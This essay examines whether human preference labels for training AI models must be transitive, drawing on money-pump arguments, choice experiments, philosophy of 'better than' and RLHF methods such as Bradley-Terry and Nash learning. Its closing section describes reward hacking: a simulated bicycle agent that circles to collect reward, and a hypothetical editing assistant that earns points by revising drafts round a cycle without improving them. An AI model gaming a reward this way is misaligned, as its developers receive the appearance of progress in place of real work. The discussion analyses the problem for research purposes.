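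The clearest results come from *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990). According to the description of the experiment in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), subjects whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of trades that lost them money. The subjects soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new pairs of bets.

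Loomes and colleagues also review later work in which Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and a colleague found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where the subjects had no money to lose. In another version, subjects learned from made-up examples of money pumps without losing anything.

These results support the money-pump argument in one respect. People tend to give up their inconsistent answers after losing money through them, as one would expect if they regard the inconsistency as a fault. But Chu and Chu compelled the trades, whereas the philosophical argument concerns an agent who is free to refuse every offer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would have made the losing trades voluntarily.

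Loomes and colleagues also tested whether ordinary market experience has the same effect, using repeated markets in which nobody exploited individual traders. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not decline. They point out that people rarely meet a transparent money pump outside a confidence trick, and probably protect themselves more through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by making their preferences consistent. A labeller gets even less feedback than these traders did, so practice alone is unlikely to remove cycles from a dataset.

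### A model that both labels and acts

A language model that labels thousands of pairs looks more like the single agent in the money-pump argument than a crowd does, because the same trained model gives every answer and doesn't change from day to day. But its answers may vary from run to run or, as Mistral-7B's often did, with the order of the options.

If such a model also made trades, its sensitivity to order would be a more basic weakness than a cycle, because a trader could exploit it with only two items. Suppose the model favours whichever option comes second. A trader who always listed the new option second could get it to trade A for B, and then B for a slightly worse copy of A. This would exploit a failure of asymmetry, and making the model's labels transitive across three or more items would not necessarily prevent such trades.

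A model that only labels has nothing to lose, just like a crowdworker, but a model that also spends money can lose it. Suppose an assistant books hotels by comparing them two at a time, and can cancel and rebook for a fee. If its comparisons form a cycle, it could book A, switch to C, switch to B, and then switch back to A, paying a fee each time. Because the assistant holds something it can exchange and receives a series of offers, its cyclic preferences can lose its user money in practice, and the developer should fix them.

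The developer could do so by making the comparisons transitive, having the assistant compare all the hotels at once, or stopping it from paying to return to a hotel it has already given up. Gustafsson would say that the last option leaves the irrational preferences in place, but the user may not care as long as the assistant doesn't waste their money.

Even for this assistant, extending the argument from its trades to its labels would require the developer to show that the comparisons it makes as a judge also guide it as a buyer. The developer could test this by having the model label pairs of hotels, offering it swaps between the same hotels, and counting how often its labels and swaps agree. Preference reversals are a reason not to assume that they will, since people often fail a similar test. If the labels are used to train a different model, the trained model is the one at risk of exploitation,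 and its preferences may differ from its judge's.

### People who accept transitivity and break it

If labellers want their judgments to be transitive, a developer may have a reason to make them so even if no trader could profit from intransitive ones.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this kind of endorsement with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The experiment had three parts:

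1. Subjects saw six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, and decided whether each rule should choose for them. Someone who accepted transitivity, and who chose lottery A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. Someone who declined would choose between A and C in person.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected to provoke violations.
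3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Most subjects (83%) let the transitivity rule determine their choices. To check that people were not just agreeing with any rule they were shown, the researchers also offered the reverse rule, under which A over B and B over C lead to C over A. Only 11% accepted it.

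Of the subjects who accepted transitivity, 43% broke it at least once. Across all six rules, subjects who had accepted a rule were no less likely to break it than subjects who had not accepted it.

The subjects who had accepted transitivity faced 41 violations, and this is what they did:

| Response | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit transitivity | 66% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% |
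| Dropped transitivity and kept their choices | 5% |
| Did both, or changed their choices and were still inconsistent | 12% |

By contrast, nobody changed their lottery choices to fit the reverse rule, and subjects resolved half of the 22 violations by dropping it. So a general tendency to obey any rule they have accepted does not fully explain the revisions.

This is the best evidence for what Rodemann and colleagues say about limited comprehension, and it is stronger for transitivity than for most other rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that subjects revised their choices towards the real rule more than towards its reverse in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. Earlier studies had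 likewise found that people want to correct violations of transitivity. But in other experiments people kept violating a different rule, independence, even after hearing the arguments for it, so people do not regard every departure from decision theory as a mistake.

The evidence for transitivity is still thin, because the revision result comes from 41 violations in one laboratory. Bayle and colleagues ran a new experiment with 451 people online but tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because too few people accept and then break the reverse of transitivity. The effect appeared again but was smaller. By their measure, participants corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 71% in the original laboratory data. About half of the online participants also accepted the reverse rule, which suggests many were not paying close attention. Crowdworkers who label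 text online may resemble this group more than they resemble the laboratory students. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments since 2010 that test whether people regard such violations as mistakes.

### Correcting a label without asking

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that when people want to follow a rule, a policymaker might make them better off by giving them an option that fits the rule, even one they would not have chosen. Rodemann and colleagues propose something similar, and the experiment gives the idea some support. The 83% who accepted transitivity agreed to let it settle a comparison they had not made. But the researchers had asked them first, and the other 17% could make the choice themselves.

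Overruling a label that someone has already given is harder to justify. In about a fifth of the violations, subjects who had accepted transitivity either left their choices inconsistent or gave up the rule. Some may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that charged a dollar for choosing without a rule, subjects left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time they could revise their choices for a given rule, and 65% the last time. Even so, a developer who corrects every cycle can't tell tired labellers from those who meant their labels.

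Even a labeller who fully accepts transitivity leaves the developer with a problem, because the rule doesn't say which label is wrong. Reversing any one of the three labels in a cycle produces a ranking:

- If C over A is the mistake, the ranking is A > B > C.
- If A over B is the mistake, it is B > C > A.
- If B over C is the mistake, it is C > A > B.

Each summary comes first in one of these rankings and last in another. The labeller's commitment to transitivity is a reason to choose one of the three rankings, but it doesn't help decide which. People do have views about how to resolve an inconsistency. In the experiments with grizzly bears, subjects who learned from the money pump mainly lowered their prices for the long shot. A program that relied only on the inconsistency could just as well have changed their choices instead.

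The case for correction is weaker still when the labels come from several people. The hundred labellers who rank the three summaries may all accept transitivity, and none of them has broken it. They have no mistake to recognise, so "limited comprehension" can't explain the cycle in their combined labels.

A developer who can trace a cycle to one labeller can instead show that person the three labels together and ask which, if any, they want to withdraw. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used this approach with 596 Cornell students who had made hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. When the students were shown their inconsistent choices and allowed to reconsider, their new choices were, on average, more consistent with almost all of the rules tested.

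## If labels are evaluations rather than choices, must they still be transitive?

A money pump works on someone who takes whatever they prefer each time a trader offers a swap. Developers usually ask labellers which response is better or more helpful, rather than which they would take. A labeller can make that judgement without wanting either response.

The label "A over B" can report a choice, meaning that the labeller would choose A if both were on offer, or an evaluation, meaning that the labeller judges A better than B by some standard. The money-pump argument works only if labels report choices, so if they report evaluations, transitivity needs a different defence.

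### Judging and choosing

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates several things that people call a preference. When a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad, he only wants to know which one she chooses. Hausman calls this kind of preference a choice ranking. When a politician such as Margaret Thatcher prefers one policy to another, she is judging that one policy is better, which Hausman calls a comparative evaluation.

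A comparative evaluation can be partial, comparing two things on one criterion, or total, taking into account everything the person considers relevant. In Hausman's example, Thatcher might object to government health care on ideological grounds but favour strengthening the National Health Service on political grounds. She has to weigh these considerations against each other before she has a total ranking.

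Total evaluations are closely tied to choice. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), Hausman argues that preferences in economics must be total, because a ranking that left out something a person cares about, such as a moral commitment, would not determine what she does. Someone whose total evaluations form a cycle therefore has the kind of preferences that a money pump exploits, whether we read the labels as choices or as evaluations. With partial evaluations, such as judgments on a single criterion, a person can judge one option better and choose another. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), denies that economists need any such definition of preference, but the difference between judging on one criterion and judging on all of them remains whether or not he is right.

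A labeller asked "Which response is more helpful?" evaluates the responses in only one respect. Even "Which response is better overall?" usually covers only what the guidelines count as relevant, not whether the labeller would enjoy reading the answer or ever use it. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers were instructed to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could give one pair of responses opposite labels under these two instructions without changing their mind about either response.

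Hausman gives another reason not to equate preference with choice. Suppose I move first in a game, and you then pick the outcome from those my move leaves open. To move sensibly, I need preferences among those outcomes, even though I will never choose between them. If preferring meant choosing, I would have no preferences among them. A paid annotator who compares two replies to a stranger's email is always in this position, because someone else will send the reply.

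None of this proves that evaluations are transitive. Hausman lists transitivity among the axioms that economists assume, but he treats it as an idealisation and accepts that people's rankings of large sets are rarely perfectly transitive. The idealisation is reasonable for somebody choosing from a shortlist of cars, but a complete and transitive ranking of complex alternatives in general would be "a remarkable intellectual achievement".

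### Inconsistent by what standard?

The choice reading also needs a standard. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a dinner guest might decline the last apple in the basket but take an apple when there are two. Taken alone, these choices seem to conflict, since the guest picks nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. The conflict disappears once we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple.

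Three labels that form a cycle look inconsistent because we assume the labeller was answering the same question each time.

### Can the link to trading be restored?

An examiner can rank essays without wanting to own any of them, and a labeller can judge C more helpful than A without being willing to trade A for C. If so, the trader has no swap to offer. A defender of the money-pump argument might reply that judgments and trades are still connected in some way, so that a fault in the trades reveals a fault in the judgments.

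*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) asks how strong the connection between an attitude and a trade would have to be. It mainly concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable given a person's degrees of belief but together guarantee a loss. It then extends the same reasoning to money pumps. The connection has to be strong enough to blame the attitude for the loss, yet weak enough to be true, and according to the post no version manages both:

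- **The attitude always leads to the trade.** The loss would then reflect on the attitude. But a preference also shows in what someone hopes for, fears and plans, so a person could have the preference and still refuse to pay.
- **The attitude usually leads to the trade.** This is plausible, but the fault may now lie in the response. If falling in love reliably made someone eat mud and leaves for a week, we would not call the love irrational.
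- **The attitude rationally requires, or at least permits, the trade.** The argument then defeats itself. If cyclic preferences are irrational, the person should repair them before acting, so rationality never told them to make the losing trades.
- **The attitude gives some reason for the trade, which other reasons can outweigh.** Someone may believe that a car is two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief separately would lose £4,500, but there is nothing wrong with holding both.

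The charge of self-defeat seems weak against Gustafsson's pump. That argument can assume that the cyclic preferences are rational and derive the needless payment from that assumption, so it never requires anyone to act on preferences already known to be irrational. The post also points out that a long series of probable trades may hardly ever happen. If each of 1,000 beliefs leads to the expected bet 99% of the time, the full set of losing bets occurs about once in 23,000 attempts. But a cycle of three needs only three trades, and if each happens 99% of the time, all three happen about 97% of the time.

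But the connection is much looser for labels than in any of these versions, because someone who judges a response more helpful to a stranger may have no reason to want it. A better defense of transitivity would not rely on trades.

### The trader as a dramatic device

Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookie who sells tickets that pay a pound of gold. The bookie values a ticket on Stewball and a ticket on Molly at one ounce each, but assigns a value of four ounces to a ticket that pays if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two single tickets for two ounces, sell the bookie an either-horse ticket for four, and keep the two-ounce difference whatever the result.

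The bookie has made a mistake even if no such customer ever comes in. The two single tickets together pay the same as the either-horse ticket, so the bookie has valued the same thing at both two ounces and four. Skyrms attributes this view to Frank Ramsey, for whom the cunning bettor was only "a dramatic device" and the loss was a symptom of a deeper incoherence.

*Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (Christensen, 1996) removes betting behaviour from the Dutch book argument. An agent with beliefs but no preferences would never bet, yet something would be wrong with its beliefs if it thought rain more likely than rain-or-snow. Christensen therefore proposes that a degree of belief "sanctions" certain odds as fair, whether or not the believer would bet at those odds. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that together guarantee a loss, the beliefs are defective.

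This is the closest model for a labeller who only judges. We could say that if C is judged better than A, swapping A for C counts as an improvement. A cycle would then give three improvements in a row that lead back to A, which looks absurd.

But the analogy is incomplete, because the bookie put two prices on one thing, whereas the labeller judged three different pairs once each. To show that the labeller holds contradictory opinions about A and C, we have to assume transitivity, so that ranking A over B and B over C commits them to ranking A over C.

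The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises a similar problem for Christensen. A person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, so bets that are acceptable one at a time need not be acceptable together. Christensen later limited the argument to "simple agents" who value nothing but money and value each dollar equally. According to the entry, the fault then lies in the beliefs and preferences taken together, so the argument does not show that the beliefs alone are defective. The corresponding assumption for swaps would be that improvements add up, which anyone who defends a cycle denies.

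In 2013 Gustafsson returned to the point that Mr. S. cannot choose satisfactorily among the three professorships, even if nobody asks him for bribes. The usual escapes, foresight and sticking to a plan, only work against a sequence of offers, so they are irrelevant to an argument that rests on this single choice.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that this argument tacitly assumes that preferences between pairs settle what someone prefers among three options, which they need not do. Broome's traveller thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Offered all three, the traveller can happily go to Rome. Levy extends the point to cases where nothing like cowardice distinguishes the options. A person might prefer C to A when those are the only two options, but have no such preference when B is also available,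 and so take A without regret. They could also pick at random. Either way, they keep their cyclic pairwise preferences and are content with their choice.

Levy's reply works well for choices, which often depend on the options available, but it's harder to accept for many of labellers' judgments. If summary C is more accurate than summary A, it stays more accurate when summary B is added, because adding B doesn't change the number of errors in either. This suggests that reading labels as evaluations might give transitivity a firmer basis than the money-pump argument did.

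### Is "better than" transitive by its meaning?

Broome holds that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, then Ann is taller than Cara, and someone who denies this has failed to understand "taller". This argument doesn't depend on anyone making trades. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) report that philosophers and linguists widely assume the same for every adjective that comes in degrees, including "flat", "silly" and "good". Their evidence is that it sounds about as bad as an outright contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert.

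On this view, "better" is transitive if it means "has more goodness", because responses can then be ranked by how much goodness they have, just as people can be ranked by height. "Beats" is different, since rock can beat scissors without having more of anything. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this argument. He also defends transitivity with a dominance principle, which says that a combination is better if each of its parts is better and the parts do not affect one another's value.

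In one example of the principle, three strangers with the same needs ask an assistant the same question, and a labeller has judged response A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

| | First user | Second user | Third user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A | B | C |
| Plan 2 | B | C | A |

According to the labels, every user gets a better response under plan 1. But both plans give one copy of each response to people in the same position, so neither plan can be better. Anyone who accepts all three labels must either deny that a plan is better when it is better for everyone, or hold that it matters which stranger gets which response. Both positions are hard to believe. Unlike the money pump, this argument involves no trades and no labeller who wants anything.

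### A case against transitivity

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin think that the meaning of "better" leaves the matter open, because they believe that they have found real cycles. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes one of Rachels's cases. It has 26 outcomes, each of which is a period of pain in one person's experience:

| Outcome | Duration | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating |
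| B | 100 years | Slightly less than A |
| C | 10,000 years | Slightly less than B |
| D | 1 million years | Slightly less than C |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 10⁴⁸ years | Mild |
| Z | 10⁵⁰ years | Slightly less than Y |

In a sequence of outcomes from A to Z, each step makes the pain slightly milder but a hundred times longer. A, a year of agony, seems better than B, a century of pain that is almost as bad. By the same reasoning, B is better than C, and so on for all 25 steps down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must be better than Z. But Rachels and Temkin judge that no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony, so Z is better than A and the 26 outcomes form a cycle.

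Two rules are enough to produce it. When two pains are about equally intense, the shorter one is better. When they differ enormously in intensity, the milder one is better because, in Rachels's view, they differ in kind. Neither rule seems foolish, and a person who followed them carefully would not be making random errors.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, explains the disagreement by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, so each outcome has a fixed place in the order and cycles are impossible. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that matter can change depending on which alternative the outcome is compared with. Duration might settle the comparison between Y and Z, while intensity settles the one between Z and A. Temkin could therefore reject Huemer's appeal to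 amounts of goodness, because on this view an outcome has no single amount of goodness that stays the same across comparisons.

One defense of transitivity, Nebel's (2018) *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, builds similar series from mixtures of good and bad experiences. An opponent of transitivity who doesn't want to reject the good altogether must then conclude that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Nebel thinks this is impossible, and so rejects the original arguments as well. This makes transitivity harder to give up, but it doesn't show which of the 26 judgments about pain was mistaken.

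*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* tries to explain the judgments away. People often simplify a comparison by ignoring a feature on which the options are similar and deciding on one where they differ. Neighbouring outcomes in Rachels's series are similar in intensity, so people would compare their duration. A and Z differ greatly in intensity, so people would take it into account again. This shortcut would make the intuitions cyclic even if the truth about the pains were not. It could easily affect labellers too. In a long series of summaries, each slightly less accurate and noticeably easier to read than the one before, a labeller might favour readability at every step and then prefer the first summary to the last.

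Even people who agree that the cycle contains a mistake disagree about where it is. Suppose we score intensity from 26 for A down to 1 for Z and multiply by the number of years. A then has 26 units of pain, B has 2,500 and Z has 10⁵⁰. By this standard, all 25 steps were right and the mistake was to call Z better than A. Someone who thinks that no amount of mild pain can equal a year of agony will keep the judgment that Z is better, and must reject at least one of the 25 steps.

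Overall, I would put more weight on transitivity than on the intuitions about 10⁵⁰ years, which nobody has any experience of judging.

 

### One standard or several

Broome's claim applies only when every comparison uses the same standard. Ann can be taller than Ben, Ben taller than Cara, and Cara older than Ann without contradiction. Similarly, a labeller can consistently judge A better than B and B better than C on accuracy, but C better than A on tone. If each label records only "better", the judgments look like a cycle, even though the labeller has answered two different questions.

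*Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity* follows Temkin in separating relations that violate transitivity from cases where transitivity doesn't apply. It doesn't apply when no single relation connects all the alternatives, as when a labeler judges some pairs on accuracy and others on tone. A cycle in those labels is therefore no evidence that "better than" is intransitive or that the labels are wrong.

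Fixing the instructions does not always solve the problem. Gustafsson mentions an example from Kenneth May in which someone assesses options on three criteria and prefers whichever wins on at least two. Suppose the guidelines for summaries contain that rule, and the three summaries rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
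| Tone | C | A | B |

Suppose a labeller's rule is to rate one response above another if it wins on at least two of accuracy, completeness and tone. A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and tone. A labeller who applies this rule perfectly will produce a cycle, even though each criterion gives a ranking and the rule never changes. Like "beats" in rock-paper-scissors, "wins on most criteria" compares two responses without measuring how good each one is. Transitivity follows only if the standard determines how good each response is by itself, for instance by adding up points.

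### What a label leaves out

A label normally records none of this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it orders two options without giving the reasons. The ordering could be a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgment. They also criticise developers for treating judgments about one norm as if they were all-things-considered preferences.

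In one proposed model, a person makes a decision in three stages. They first evaluate the options on separate values, such as honesty and helpfulness. They then try to weigh those values against one another, which may not always be possible. Finally, they decide. A preference label records only the final decision, so a developer who finds a cycle can't see whether the labeller misjudged an option on one value, weighed the values differently from one pair to the next, or had no way to weigh them.

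Many labelling tasks require a winner, even when the labeller finds the options incomparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at the risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better and still not regard them as equally good. A labeller may see two responses the same way if one is blunt but thorough and the other is kind but brief. If the labeller has to pick one, the label records a ranking that the labeller does not hold, and three such picks can form a cycle even if the labeller has no false beliefs about which response is better.

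One proposal is for developers to align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences as such. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Labellers would then at least know what question they are answering.

### Which label is wrong?

If the guidelines fix one standard that ranks all the responses without ties, then "better than" is transitive, and labels that form a cycle cannot all be true. This holds whether or not the labellers want anything or would ever trade.

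It also holds for labels from different people, to which the money-pump argument did not apply. In the earlier example, a hundred labellers had three different rankings, which produced a cycle among the majorities. All of them could be right if they were saying which summary they liked. But if they were judging which summary contained fewer factual errors, only one ranking is correct. No more than 40 of them share a ranking, so at least 60 are wrong about something, and so is at least one of the three majorities.

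But we cannot tell which label in a three-label cycle is mistaken just from knowing that a true ranking exists, or that the labeller is committed to transitivity. Two of the labels may be mistaken, in which case removing the cycle can mean deleting the only correct one. Labels without a cycle can also be wrong, since a labeller who got every comparison backwards would still be transitive.

The summaries in the table show how much depends on the details of the standard. Give three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, and count one criterion double:

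| Criterion that counts double | Points for A, B, C | Ranking | Label in the cycle that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9, 8, 7 | A > B > C | C over A |
| Completeness | 7, 9, 8 | B > C > A | A over B |
| Tone | 8, 7, 9 | C > A > B | B over C |

All three standards are transitive, and each implies that a different label is wrong. With equal weights, the summaries tie at six points each and all three labels are wrong. A developer who wants to correct the cycle therefore has to know how much accuracy, completeness and tone should count. If the guidelines don't specify that, there may be no fact about which label is wrong until somebody sets the weights.

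## Can a system trained on cyclic labels be exploited?

Labellers never have to act on their verdicts, but a system trained on those verdicts does. It has to give one summary rather than another, and it may also revise drafts, spend money or learn from its own output. Whether it can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started depends on how the developer turns the labels into actions.

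In the running example, labellers prefer A to B in 70% of labels, B to C in 70%, and C to A in 60%. Training on these labels can produce a system that no trader can money-pump, one that picks its answer by lottery, or one that pays a trader each time it goes around the cycle.

### One score per summary

If the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. These scores predict each summary's total wins correctly but, as before, wrongly predict a majority for A over C.

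A system that trades on these scores is safe from the money pump, because it accepts only trades that raise the score, and a series of such trades can't return it to the option it started with. If it starts with C, a trader can sell it B and then A, but it will then refuse both B and C.

The score that provides this safety misrepresents what the labellers prefer. An assistant trained only to maximise the score would always give A, although 60% of labels favour C over A. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens this tendency but doesn't reverse it. If the starting model gave all three summaries equally often, each summary's share after training would be proportional to exp(score/penalty weight). With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained model would give A about 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%.

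This kind of error doesn't require a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry training in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up pairwise wins. In the paper's example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red has the most pairwise wins in total because everyone prefers it to green. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 synthetic labels from this population, and it gave red almost every time.

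They also tried a population of three equal groups whose majority preferences formed a cycle. All three colours have the same number of wins, so chance differences in training decide which one scores highest. In the run they report, the model always answered green, although two thirds of the population preferred blue to green.

### When scores can match the majorities

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. If there is no cycle, the majorities form a single ranking, and the developer can score the responses by their place in it. Any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle among themselves, so checking every set of three is enough to detect any cycle.

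The theorem proves that such scores exist but doesn't prove that training will find them. In the colour example, scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would match the direction of every majority. Bradley-Terry training doesn't find them because it fits the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three labellers each draw a ranking at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. This holds even when some responses tend to rank higher than others, provided their advantages stay within fixed limits. I would not infer from this that most real preferences are cyclic. In their model, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so majority preferences across the whole population would contain no cycle, and cycles appear because only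 a few people give labels.

### A model that keeps the cycle

The general preference model from Zhang and colleagues can reproduce all three percentages. In this example, it needs only two numbers for each summary:

| Summary | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | −1 | −0.41 |

A summary's score against another is its first number times the other's second number, minus the other's first number times its own second number. A's score against B is 1 × 0.85 − 0 × 0 = 0.85, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 70% chance that A wins. B also scores 0.85 against C, and C scores 0.41 against A, which gives C a 60% chance of winning. If every summary had the same second number, only the differences between the first numbers would matter, and the result would be a Bradley-Terry model.

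This model describes the labels accurately but doesn't determine what an assistant should do. The instruction "Give the response that people prefer" doesn't identify which summary to give when each one loses to another, the same problem Mr. S. had in choosing among his three professorships.

### Choosing by lottery

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of answer as a game between two language models. Both models answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Each model's objective is to maximize its own chance of winning. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither model can raise that chance by changing how it answers. A model that plays the equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against any opponent.

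The equilibrium for the three summaries takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose one model gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, and count two identical answers as half a win each. An opponent who always gives the same summary then wins with these probabilities:

- Always A: 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.4c
- Always B: 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.7c
- Always C: 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5c

In equilibrium none of these can exceed 0.5, or the opponent would switch to that summary. In a three-way cycle they must all equal 0.5. Since a, b and c add up to 1, the first line gives 0.2b = 0.1c, so c is twice b. The second line gives a = c. The model therefore gives A two fifths of the time, B one fifth and C two fifths.

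Putting these numbers back in confirms the calculation. An opponent who always gives A wins 0.20 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.50 of the time, and opponents who always give B or always give C also win 0.50 of the time. By contrast, a model that always gives A loses 60% of the time to one that always gives C.

In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the majority's lead in the comparison that leaves it out. The comparison between A and C is the closest, so B gets the smallest share, even though it beats C by a large majority.

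Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, call this solution a maximal lottery, a random draw that no other random draw beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the target of Nash learning is the same lottery. When they trained Gemma to approximate it on the cyclic colour preferences, the model gave each colour about a third of the time.

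*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the same solution a minimax winner and proves that training on scores can miss it. In the running example, with equal starting probabilities, a model trained on the Bradley-Terry scores gives A most often and C least often, however strong the penalty, so it can never give A and C equally often with B behind them.

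A lottery isn't always necessary. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, always giving one response is an equilibrium if and only if that response beats every other. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium is to always give the fourth. The fourth also has the most wins in total, so a Bradley-Terry model trained equally on every pair would rank it first too, even though no set of scores can match every majority in the cycle.

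### Two meanings of "exploitable"

Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if some opponent can beat it more than half the time. The assistant that always gives A is exploitable in this sense, because a rival that always gives C wins 60% of comparisons. But a money pump works only if a system's own choices lead it back to where it started. Here the rival takes nothing from the assistant, and the assistant never pays for something it could have kept for free.

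No opponent can beat the lottery more than half the time, but that guarantee doesn't protect it from a trader who offers swaps one at a time. Each offer involves only two summaries, and the equilibrium between two summaries is to take the one that beats the other. A system that recalculated the equilibrium for every offer would swap A for C, C for B, and B for a slightly worse copy of A.

To avoid this, the system has to pick once at random from all three summaries and keep the result. Levy similarly argued that people can hold cyclic preferences between pairs and still pick at random from the full set without regret. The random choice protects the system only if the developer also limits when the system can choose again.

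### Going round the loop

Some systems choose repeatedly. For example, an assistant might keep one summary, generate a challenger, ask a judge which is better, and keep the winner. If the judge reports the majority verdict, an assistant that starts with A moves to C, then to B, and then back to A. If it picks each challenger at random from the other two summaries, returning to A takes six comparisons on average, and each one uses compute.

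The assistant's computing bill takes the place of the trader's fees, so no trader is needed. Even the standard pump works on the assistant, because the assistant makes each comparison without taking later ones into account.

A scalar reward model doesn't necessarily break the loop if the developer keeps retraining it. Suppose that in each round the developer mostly compares the current answer with the alternatives, fits scores to the new labels alone, and trains the assistant on those scores:

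| Current answer | Main comparisons | Ranking by the new scores | Next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A with B, A with C | C > A > B | C |
| C | C with A, C with B | B > C > A | B |
| B | B with A, B with C | A > B > C | A |

Every reward model in the table is transitive, and so are the labels in every round. The cycle appears only across rounds.

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) observed this behaviour in a simulation with three responses, preferred in a cycle by majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. They repeatedly applied direct preference optimisation, which assumes a Bradley-Terry model, and collected new labels each time. The simulated model gave one response almost every time, then switched to another, and went round the cycle without settling on the equilibrium.

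In a separate experiment, each round of training Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, took about five hours on eight graphics processors. At that rate, a three-round cycle would take about 15 hours and leave the developer with the model they started with.

A simulated robot in Swamy and colleagues' work shows the same motion. The researchers divided the ground into slices, like a pizza, and compared the robot's runs by where they ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the next slice around the circle. If two runs ended in the same slice, the one that ended further from the centre won. As training went on, the robot's finishing point moved around the centre in full circles.

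The researchers wanted an average over all of training, and it did spread over all the slices, as the minimax winner should. But a developer who kept only the latest version would get whichever direction the robot favoured at the time. Averaging is also awkward for language models because it can require storing and running many old versions.

### An agent that profits from the circle

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning in which an agent gained by going in circles. The agent was learning to ride a simulated bicycle, and it earned a reward for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away. It collected reward by riding in tiny circles near the start. The agent gained from this cycle, but its designers didn't get a bicycle that travelled to the goal.

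An editing assistant could do the same if it earned a reward for every revision that a judge preferred to the previous draft. If the rewards were the general preference model's scores, revising A to C, C to B, and B back to A would earn 0.41 + 0.85 + 0.85, or about 2.1 points per cycle, without improving the summary.

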